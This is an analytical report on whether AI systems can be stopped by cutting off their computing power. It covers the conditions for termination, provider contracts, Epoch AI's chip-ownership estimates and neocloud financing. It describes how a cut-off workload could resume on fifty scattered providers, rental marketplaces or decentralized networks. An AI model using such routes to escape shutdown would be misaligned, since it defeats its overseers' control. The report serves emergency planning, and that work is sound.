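# Smaller GPU clouds, rental marketplaces and decentralized compute networks as limits on cutting off an AI system's computing power

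## What cutting off computing power requires

An AI system is software, and it stops when the computers running it stop. Many AI developers rent those computers from companies that house and power them and give customers access over the internet. In termination, a provider ends a customer's access to computing power, which stops the customer's workloads on that provider's machines. Termination appeals to people who plan for AI emergencies because it doesn't require anyone to understand the system or win its cooperation. Whether it works depends on which providers have suitable machines, what they can see of their customers, and what agreements they have signed.

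### Chips, clusters and accounts

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed for drawing images on screens. A server, or node, is a complete computer with its own memory and storage, and often holds eight AI chips. Fast network links join servers into a cluster, which can work on a single job. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call such a job a "workload", meaning a particular piece of software running on particular hardware. A data center is the building that provides clusters with power and cooling.

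Customers reach the hardware through a cloud account, which links an identity and a means of payment to the right to start and stop machines. To open an account under the standard customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a customer needs a valid email address and a valid form of payment. A provider can close an account, but accounts don't correspond closely to people or models, since a company may hold several accounts and one account may run many unrelated workloads.

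Training is when a model learns from data, and inference is when the finished model runs to produce outputs. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government, would take tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips about three months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one running copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Most AI computing still goes to inference because companies run so many copies for so many people. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its own workload.

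Cutting off part of the computing power disrupts a training run more than it disrupts copies of a finished model. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, so losing a large part of them stalls the run or slows it badly. Copies of a finished model work independently, so if a provider stops half of them, the other half keep running.

### Why hosting companies look like a chokepoint

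A chokepoint is a point where a few parties can stop an activity. The best-known argument for treating computing power as a chokepoint comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They compared computing power with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found it easier to govern for four reasons.

Computing power is detectable because large clusters take up a lot of space and electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws an estimated 25 megawatts or more, not counting cooling. Computing power is also excludable, since whoever has a chip can stop others from using it by cutting its power or network connection, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and rate them by operations per second. Its supply chain is also very concentrated. In early 2024,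 TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU design.

These properties do not all help termination equally. Control over factories and lithography machines determines who can get new chips, but a customer facing termination is using chips that somebody has already bought, and those would keep running if TSMC refused to make more. Termination requires excludability and concentration among the companies that host chips. Sastry and colleagues found that hosting was also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominating the market outside China, but this can change even if chipmaking stays as concentrated as it is.

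They acknowledged other limits. Finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it. A small deployment may escape notice because one copy of a model needs so little hardware, and spreading training over many sites could make even large runs harder to detect. They advised aiming controls at industrial-scale computing and leaving small-scale use alone. That protects privacy and spares small firms, but it leaves small-scale capacity largely outside the controls.

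Later work on AI emergencies has taken up the idea of cutting off computing power. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts data centers among the things an out-of-control AI system would depend on. Of his three classes of response, denial of computing infrastructure ranks above targeted isolation and below shutting down electric power. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) similarly gives hosting companies the task of suspending or restricting access to hardware. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutdown is technically fairly straightforward while a system runs only in data centers, but much harder, and perhaps infeasible, once it has spread widely over personal computers.

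### Four conditions

Termination stops an AI system only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone identifies the workload and the account behind it.
2. The provider is technically able to stop it.
3. The provider is willing to stop it, or someone can compel the provider.
4. The workload cannot soon resume on other hardware.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar assumptions behind the idea of an off switch, and adds that cutting off the computing power must not create a greater hazard than it ends. This matters where hospitals or utilities run on the same account as the AI system, but it affects whether to terminate the account more than whether termination would work.

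**Identification.** Investigators have to trace the damage to a machine, and the machine to an account. A provider has billing records, chip counts and measurements of network traffic, which Heim and colleagues think are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference. In one experiment, software that classified jobs from such measurements was right 95 percent of the time across ten types of model, but researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, and real customers' jobs are less uniform. The provider cannot tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data, so it will often need someone else to identify the account.

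Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit is a useful case, although it concerned surveillance data rather than a runaway AI. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian published allegations that the intelligence unit kept a huge store of intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, Smith said that Microsoft had never opened the customer's content and had relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. So a provider can find the right account without looking inside it, but in this case the search took weeks and began only after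 a newspaper report.

Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as "highly feasible" and note that providers do it widely, since they control the hardware both physically and through management software. They judged that a provider cannot currently stop one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider that closes an account therefore stops the harmless jobs in it too. Companies that serve models directly can be more selective. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies four (Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) that document some part of a procedure for slowing, suspending or ending access. Anthropic's procedure includes all three steps, but none of the four companies covers everything required by the paper's definition of an off-switch.

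Cutting off computing power requires a provider that is willing to act or can be compelled to. Standard contracts give providers wide discretion to suspend customers. AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, and may terminate the contract at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Similarly, the *Terms of Service* of CoreWeave, an American company that specializes in renting out AI chips, allow it to suspend a customer's reserved machines as soon as it discovers a material violation.

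A large customer can negotiate very different terms. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, CoreWeave may suspend service only if a legal order expressly requires it, a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a binding demand, OpenAI requests it or hasn't paid its bills, or there is an agreed outage or an event beyond CoreWeave's control. CoreWeave may not suspend service on its own judgment that the use is dangerous. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave can claim indemnity but can't terminate the agreement for that reason. Even after a valid termination, service continues for a transition period, whose length CoreWeave removed from the public copy.

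Such terms make commercial sense because a developer serving many users cannot let a supplier switch it off over a disputed reading of a policy. They still allow termination, but they move the decision from CoreWeave to courts and regulators. The speed of the response then depends on whether an authority has the power to issue a binding demand and can do so quickly. AWS could act on an informal government request under its standard terms, but CoreWeave probably could not under these. AWS may have made similar promises to its own largest AI customers, which its standard terms would not show.

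**The customer must be unable to resume quickly.** In the Microsoft case, the customer, an Israeli military unit, seems to have been ready. The Guardian reported, in an extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. According to Lawfare, Israeli military officials said that the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that operations were not damaged. Those officials had good reason to play down the loss, and an army has more resources than most customers. Still, the termination may have ended little more than the unit's use of Microsoft's services.

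To resume after being cut off, an AI system needs a copy of its model and somewhere to run it. The copy may be easy to get if the model is open-weight, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, write that running even an open-weight model at scale takes specialized hardware, which typically sits in centralized clusters and costs more than most actors can afford. If they are right, the limiting factor is spare capacity, meaning suitable hardware that is switched on, not under contract and available to a new customer immediately.

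### One provider and fifty

Suppose a company runs a model on 4,000 chips and an authority decides that it must stop. The chips could all come from one provider, or from fifty providers supplying eighty each.

A customer that rents 4,000 chips from one provider has a large account that stands out in the provider's records. If the customer instead rents eighty chips from each of fifty providers, investigators must find fifty small accounts that each resemble ordinary business, and no provider can see the customer's total use unless the providers share information. Fifty engineering teams then have to act instead of one, and some may have nobody on duty at night. Whether the providers will or must comply depends on fifty contracts and perhaps a dozen legal systems. If only one provider cuts the customer off, the customer has to replace just eighty chips rather than all 4,000.

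Suppose fifty providers each hold eighty of the chips, and each has a 95 percent chance of acting in time, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty do so is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent. On average, two or three providers fail to act and about 200 chips stay on. Termination would then remove 95 percent of the capacity, which would cripple a training run. It probably would not stop every copy of a finished model, because even one provider's eighty chips are more than the few dozen that Sastry and colleagues thought one copy might need. Independence is a simplification, because providers under one law and one alert system would tend to act together, and any outside the law's reach would tend to fail together.

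### Who holds the switch

Although this report has so far treated "the provider" as one company, one party may own a chip, another operate it, a third rent it and a fourth use it. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, counts chips as belonging to the cloud company that provides them, even if an AI developer uses them. By that measure, OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave provide most of OpenAI's computing power, and Amazon and Google provide most of Anthropic's. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out to its own customers, which adds another company to the chain. Ownership can also be unclear when outside investors hold a share through a joint venture or a lender has the chips as collateral.

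Each of these parties can stop something different. An owner can take its hardware back or decline to renew a lease, but that is slow. The operator runs the power, the network and the management software, so it can cut off a machine directly. A renter that sublets can close one customer's account without affecting the others. The user can halt a single model and keep everything else running, which none of the others can do without looking at code or data. An order sent to the wrong party may therefore fail to stop the intended system. For example, a small cloud that operates machines for Microsoft may not know who Microsoft's customers are, but Microsoft knows who holds each account.

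When Google runs its Gemini models on its own chips, it fills all four roles, so there is no customer to cut off. Google would have to shut off the computing power itself, either by choice or because a government forced it to. Heim and colleagues count this internal use as providing computing power, so that a company could not avoid their proposed rules by serving only itself.

### Providers outside the largest five

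Hyperscalers are the five largest owners of AI computing capacity: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Heim and colleagues use the term more broadly, also including Apple and several Chinese companies. Three kinds of provider outside those five companies rent out AI chips.

- A **neocloud** is a newer, smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda or Nscale.
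- A **rental marketplace** is a company's platform on which many independent owners rent out their GPUs to strangers.
- A **decentralized compute network** matches GPU owners with renters and settles payment through a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

A neocloud usually runs the machines and manages the customer's account, so it can cut off a customer's computing power much as a hyperscaler can. A marketplace company may manage the account while other people run the machines. On a decentralized network, it can be unclear whether anyone can close an account. Kryś and colleagues describe the extreme case, a peer-to-peer network whose machines coordinate among themselves with no obvious point of intervention. In mid-2025, they knew of no fully decentralized training network, though some of the companies involved had said they aimed to build one.

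## How much AI computing capacity lies outside the largest providers

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The other 29 percent belonged to Chinese companies, the AI developer xAI, neoclouds, state-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. To anyone trying to cut off an AI system's computing power, the number of these other owners matters as much as their share of capacity.

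### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Chip companies rarely disclose exact sales, and few buyers disclose their purchases, so Epoch AI estimates both. Its *AI Chip Sales* uses company earnings, prices and press reports to estimate how many AI chips the five main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold in recent years. A second model then estimates who owns those chips.

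Because AI chips differ widely in speed, Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The conversion compares how many 8-bit operations (simple arithmetic on low-precision numbers) each chip can perform per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to Nvidia.

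Chips designed by Google, Amazon and Huawei are easy to assign to owners, because Google and Amazon kept theirs, at least through 2025, and Huawei sells almost entirely to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and often sells through server manufacturers. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them. For example, analysts put Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-center products made up about 88 percent of the total, so Microsoft's share of data-center revenue was about 21 percent.

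Epoch AI then compared these shares with what the companies spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

Revenue also understates how many chips the hyperscalers get, since they pay less for each one. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one-half and *d* between 5 and 10 percent, their share of chips is roughly 3 to 6 percent larger than their share of revenue.

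Because these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input from a plausible range and calculates who would own what. Epoch AI uses the median as the headline figure and the middle 90 percent of the results as the range. For the chips Google designs, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The simulation captures only the uncertainty its designers thought to include, and much of the evidence on individual buyers dates from 2024 or early 2025. The 71 percent figure is a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be off by several points.

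### A larger share of a much larger total

The hyperscalers' share of AI computing capacity rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025, even though smaller providers were also growing quickly. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, went from 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 to nearly 500,000 two years later.

Capacity outside the hyperscalers grew a great deal even as the market became more concentrated. The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly tripled in 2025, which implies a little under 7 million at the end of 2024. If the share outside the hyperscalers was then no higher than the 37 percent of early 2024, those owners had at most 2.5 million. A year later they had about 5.8 million, so someone looking for capacity outside the largest companies had more than twice as much to search.

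Epoch AI has also published a lower figure for the hyperscalers, writing in its newsletter that the five controlled "about two-thirds" of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. *Geopolitics of AI*, an index of Epoch AI's work, gives the 71 percent figure under a headline reading "over two-thirds". A correction probably explains most of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), on April 15 it removed about 1 million H100-equivalents belonging to Oracle that it had also counted under "Other" owners. Removing them would cut the world total from 21 million to 20 million but leave the hyperscalers' 14.2 million unchanged, raising their share from 68 to 71 percent. The dates don't quite fit, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), dated April 6, already has "over 70%", though Epoch AI may have edited it later.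 The methodology also gives a figure of around 60 percent, but it covers only Nvidia chips. The hyperscalers' share is higher when the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are included.

Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its trend because the data were not final, and the later evidence is indirect. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the five hyperscalers accounted for slightly over 50 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Earlier in 2025, four of them, excluding Meta, had accounted for about the same share. Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth. It also supports neoclouds, partly by investing in them, so that a few powerful buyers don't dominate its market.

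Google's own chips shift capacity toward the largest providers. Broadcom, which produces them with Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Google will not own all of these chips, since Anthropic has ordered enough to own perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the year's production.

Total capacity has kept growing, whichever way the share has moved. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's stock to grow about threefold again that year. If it does, and the hyperscalers still hold 71 percent, everyone else will have about 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, nearly as much as the whole world had a year earlier.

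### What makes up the other 29 percent

Of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, 29 percent, or 5.8 million, lie outside the largest providers. Chinese companies hold about 1 million, just over 5 percent of the world total. xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX and runs two very large data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 0.6 million. That leaves about 4.2 million for neoclouds, state-backed projects, businesses and laboratories.

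CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of data-center capacity in operation at the end of 2025, or about 780,000 H100-equivalents if its ratio of computing capacity to power matched OpenAI's. OpenAI, which also relies mainly on Nvidia chips, had 1,900 megawatts, which Epoch AI converts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 916 per megawatt. Epoch AI's own estimate for CoreWeave, which follows the company's growth quarter by quarter, is 781,000, or 852,000 including chips it had bought but not yet installed. The close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because both estimates assume that the buyer's mix of chips resembled Nvidia's overall sales.

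| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.0 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.8 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

The last row is a remainder, so errors in any other row also affect it. One rough check is Epoch AI's estimate that about a quarter of Nvidia's chips belong to owners it doesn't track individually, and a quarter of 13 million is 3.3 million.

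Nobody has published a full breakdown of the AI computing capacity outside the largest providers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names neoclouds as probably the most important category after the hyperscalers, with at least dozens of companies. About 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States back to build national capacity. Nvidia says that customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom account for most of this revenue. Companies, many of them neoclouds, own most of these projects, so the two categories overlap heavily. Among ordinary businesses, the carmaker Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

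Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs in publicly known systems as of July 1, 2026. Among systems using the H100 and its close relatives, the American neocloud Voltage Park has 24,000 GPUs and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 23,536. For the newer Blackwell generation, Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 in Munich, and SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea have 4,000 each. Each of these smaller owners holds well under 1 percent of the world's capacity.

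Most AI computing systems never appear on public lists. Air Street Press found about 461,000 working GPUs of the H100's generation, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million in 2024 alone. A regulator starting from public information would miss most of the hardware, though hyperscalers hold some of what is missing.

Some owners outside the largest providers could also become very large. Humain, a Saudi company, has announced plans for up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025. But announcements are a poor guide to what gets built. Of the systems that Air Street Press tracks using this family of chips, just under 5 percent of the GPUs were running by July 2026, and roughly 80 percent had only been announced.

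### How many companies would have to act

The five hyperscalers control 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the three largest control about half. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. The other four own about 9.2 million between them, so the two largest of those four must own at least 4.6 million, which brings the share held by the top three to at least 48 percent. The true figure is probably above 50 percent, because the four are not equal in size and Microsoft buys far more chips than Oracle.

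Reaching 90 percent is much harder. Adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the total for seven companies to 15.6 million, or 78 percent. CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, those fifteen add less than 0.8 million, or about 50,000 each on average, which brings the share held by all twenty-two companies to 82 percent at most.

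The last 1.6 million would have to come from Chinese companies, neoclouds in other regions, businesses and public laboratories. How many that takes depends on how large they are:

- If five Chinese companies held all of China's 1 million, and each of the other owners had 50,000, the total would be about 40 companies.
- If all the remaining owners had 50,000 each, it would be about 55.
- If they had 20,000 each, slightly less than Voltage Park's cluster, it would be about 100.

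Covering half of the world's capacity would require three companies to act, while going from 71 to 90 percent would require between 35 and 95 more. The lower end of that range also assumes Chinese cooperation. Without that cooperation and the chips smuggled into China, only about 92 percent of the world's capacity is left, so reaching 90 percent would require nearly every other owner to act.

These larger numbers matter when a customer that loses its provider can go elsewhere, because cutting it off then requires every other provider to recognize it and turn it away.

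Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the 86 sites it tracks held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. A single site may involve several companies. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI uses them, while the data-center developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own at least part of the site.

### Ownership compared with use and revenue

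Ownership figures don't show whose models run on the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
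| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer than most because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else. The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo by its competitor OpenAI.

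Nearly all of this capacity belonged to the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. To stop a system that one of these developers was running on its usual machines, an authority would have to deal with very few companies, though the list has been getting longer. In 2026, Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

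Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the AI computing capacity in operation. The rest goes to uses such as ranking posts and advertisements on social media, models from smaller developers, copies of open-weight models, and AI for biology or robotics. Customers with these uses have less need for a hyperscaler's largest clusters, and some already rent from the smaller owners. Those owners together have 4.2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI used. But if the estimate that CoreWeave cites is right, the fifteen neoclouds that rank below it in the United States and Europe together have less than half of OpenAI's capacity.

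Ranking providers by cloud revenue gives a different order again. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, when businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19, Google 16 and Oracle 4, for a total of 65 percent. Their shares a year earlier were 29, 20, 13 and 3 percent, also totaling 65, so the four as a group had neither gained nor lost share to smaller companies.

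For termination, chip ownership is a better guide than these revenue shares, which can mislead readers about where AI runs. The shares cover ordinary storage and databases as well as AI chips, which helps explain why Amazon leads in revenue while Google leads in AI capacity. They also leave out the chips that companies use themselves, so Meta, which has no cloud business, doesn't appear even though it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic appears with 2 percent of the market even though it rents most of its hardware from other companies on the list. CoreWeave had 2 percent of revenue, compared with about 4 percent of AI chips at the end of 2025.

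### How far the figures can be trusted

The largest correction is for the delay between a chip's sale and its use. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. With the same delays, between 2.5 and 3.4 million of the 4.2 million outside the hyperscalers, China and xAI were running. The delay probably has little effect on percentage shares, unless small companies install their chips much more slowly than large ones.

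Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. Epoch AI notes that chips differ in memory and software, and that its conversion to H100-equivalents works best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. Inference depends more on how fast a chip can move data. Epoch AI's separate index for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks using tools, shows the world's capacity growing 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit operations. Newer chips evidently have a larger advantage over older ones in this work than in peak speed, so an owner with mostly older chips probably has a smaller share of the world's inference capacity than of the world's H100-equivalents.

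The "everyone else" row includes chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because of uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that none of these chips came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, and that most passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Subtracting the median estimate from the row's 4.2 million H100-equivalents leaves about 3.5 million. Counting the smuggled chips as China's raises its share of the world total from about 5 percent to 8 or 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI gets from customs records and Chinese production.

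Small owners can be hard to audit. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest may have gone to China, though that remains an allegation. If Nvidia cannot account for about 50,000 of its own chips, a regulator would struggle to find out how much capacity such a company has, let alone who is using it.

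Control of computing capacity is more concentrated than ownership because hyperscalers, including Microsoft and Meta, rent machines from neoclouds and decide who gets access to them. No public source gives the total they rent, but if it were a quarter of the 4.2 million, hyperscalers would control about 76 percent of the world's capacity instead of 71 percent.

Consumer hardware makes control of computing capacity less concentrated because individuals and small businesses own it. None of the counts above includes it. Epoch AI, for example, counts only dedicated AI chips, which leaves out the graphics cards in gaming computers and the processors in Apple's machines. Such hardware can do serious work on smaller models. Air Street Press projects that 6,557 AI research papers in 2026 will mention using Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and its successor, the H200.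 Mentions in papers don't measure capacity, however, and a gaming card has much less memory than a data-center chip.

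## Specialized GPU clouds

A neocloud can close a customer's account about as directly as Amazon or Microsoft can, but it pays for its chips differently. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet pay for data centers with cash from their businesses, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Neoclouds borrow most of the money, and lenders provide it largely because a few very large customers have promised to rent the machines. A neocloud that cut off one of those customers at an authority's request would give up income that its lenders are counting on.

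### From a loan to a running job

A large project tends to begin with a customer. CoreWeave says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it tries to "never outrun our contracts", meaning that it builds for demand customers have already committed to. An AI developer or a hyperscaler agrees to rent a block of capacity for several years, often on take-or-pay terms, which require it to pay even if it doesn't use the machines. The neocloud then borrows against the contract, the chips or both. Bajarin (2026), in *The AI Cloud Stack*, treats these deals as a measure of how urgently hyperscalers want capacity, because hyperscalers are still the main source of demand.

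CoreWeave can borrow at lower interest rates when its loans are tied to customer contracts. The company had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026. It was planning a new loan tied to such contracts, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent, about half the yield on its junk bonds. That difference would save roughly $70 million a year on every billion dollars borrowed.

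Customers also fund CoreWeave directly by paying in advance. In the third quarter of 2026, these prepayments rose by $2.1 billion, slightly more than all the cash its operations generated. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

Many neoclouds rent space from a data-center owner, who supplies the building, power and cooling, while the neocloud installs the servers and network. CoreWeave gets its power from several providers and has been adding powered land of its own, according to The Energy Mag. Others own more of what they use. Bajarin says IREN's main advantage is the power it controls, and that Nebius is moving toward its own sites.

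Bringing contracted power into operation is slow. CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract in the autumn of 2026 but only a little over 1.7 gigawatts running. More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, and Global Data Center Hub notes that the company doesn't control grid connections and permits there. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that Nebius has had delays too.

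Once the servers are running, CoreWeave assigns them to customers as "bare metal", so customers get whole machines and run their own software directly on them. CoreWeave still controls how those machines connect to the network. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, it has to keep its customers' networks separate and faces related problems even when one customer has rented an entire data center. As part of its daily work, CoreWeave also removes broken servers from customers' clusters, repairs them and holds them in a queue until a cluster needs them.

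The customer's engineers submit a job to a scheduling program, often Slurm, which assigns it to servers. Before CoreWeave updates its own software on a server, it checks with Slurm and waits for the current job to finish. In an emergency, CoreWeave would have to skip that wait.

Smaller customers rent whatever capacity the large ones have not taken, on shorter contracts. This business is lucrative when chips are scarce. CoreWeave's managers said that prices rose about 25 percent across its products in July 2026 and another 10 percent later in the quarter. They also said that GPUs from two older generations rented for 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter. But CoreWeave described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" in August, according to Fortune (2026). Customers on short contracts probably make up most of a neocloud's customers but bring in a small part of its revenue.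 They are also the customers a provider is least likely to know.

### Larger companies, and more of them

CoreWeave and Nebius are the specialized GPU clouds whose finances are easiest to follow, because both report to shareholders every quarter. CoreWeave's revenue and backlog come from its results statement. Nebius's revenue is the company's reported figure, as given in Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*, and its contracts and power target come from S&P Global (2026).

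| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $3.66 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 168% | 571% |
| Future revenue under contract | $132.5 billion (September) | More than $45 billion (June) |
| Power | Over 1.7 GW running, over 4.6 GW contracted | Target of more than 4 GW contracted |

CoreWeave's running power has doubled from 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 to 1.7 gigawatts. At the ratio of computing capacity to power in the earlier estimate of its fleet, that would support about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The true number may be higher, since newer chips do more work per watt. Growth in running power slowed from nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter to about 200 in the third.

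The backlog equals about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so most of it depends on data centers that CoreWeave has yet to switch on. The gap between plans and current revenue is wider at Nebius. It expects to spend about $27 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, according to Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was less than $2 billion.

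The number of companies has also risen. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tracked 124 GPU cloud providers in its first survey, then 169, then 209. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) put the count at 323 by September 2026. Some of that increase may reflect a wider search rather than new companies. The list also covers more than neoclouds. It includes hyperscalers and has separate groups for brokers, platforms and aggregators, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*, published when the ratings began. Still, anyone trying to contact every provider would now have a list more than two and a half times as long as the first.

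SemiAnalysis reviews only some of the companies it tracks. In the September 2026 survey it reviewed 77, and 19 earned a medal:

- CoreWeave and Nebius were in the top tier, Platinum.
- Google and Oracle were in Gold.
- Silver included Microsoft, Lambda, Firmus, TensorWave and GMI.
- Crusoe fell to Bronze.

Another 15 companies received a "Participation Ribbon", for providers that do the bare minimum. The firm reviewed 43 others but placed them lower or couldn't rate them, and it didn't review the remaining 246.

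These ratings are only a rough guide to how well a provider could cut off a customer. They measure how well its clusters suit a demanding customer, across ten categories such as reliability, storage and support. A company could earn Silver and have nobody to answer an urgent call from a regulator, and Microsoft ranks below CoreWeave but wouldn't necessarily be slower to close an account. But security is one of the ten categories, and a company that neglects the basics for paying customers probably hasn't prepared for emergencies either.

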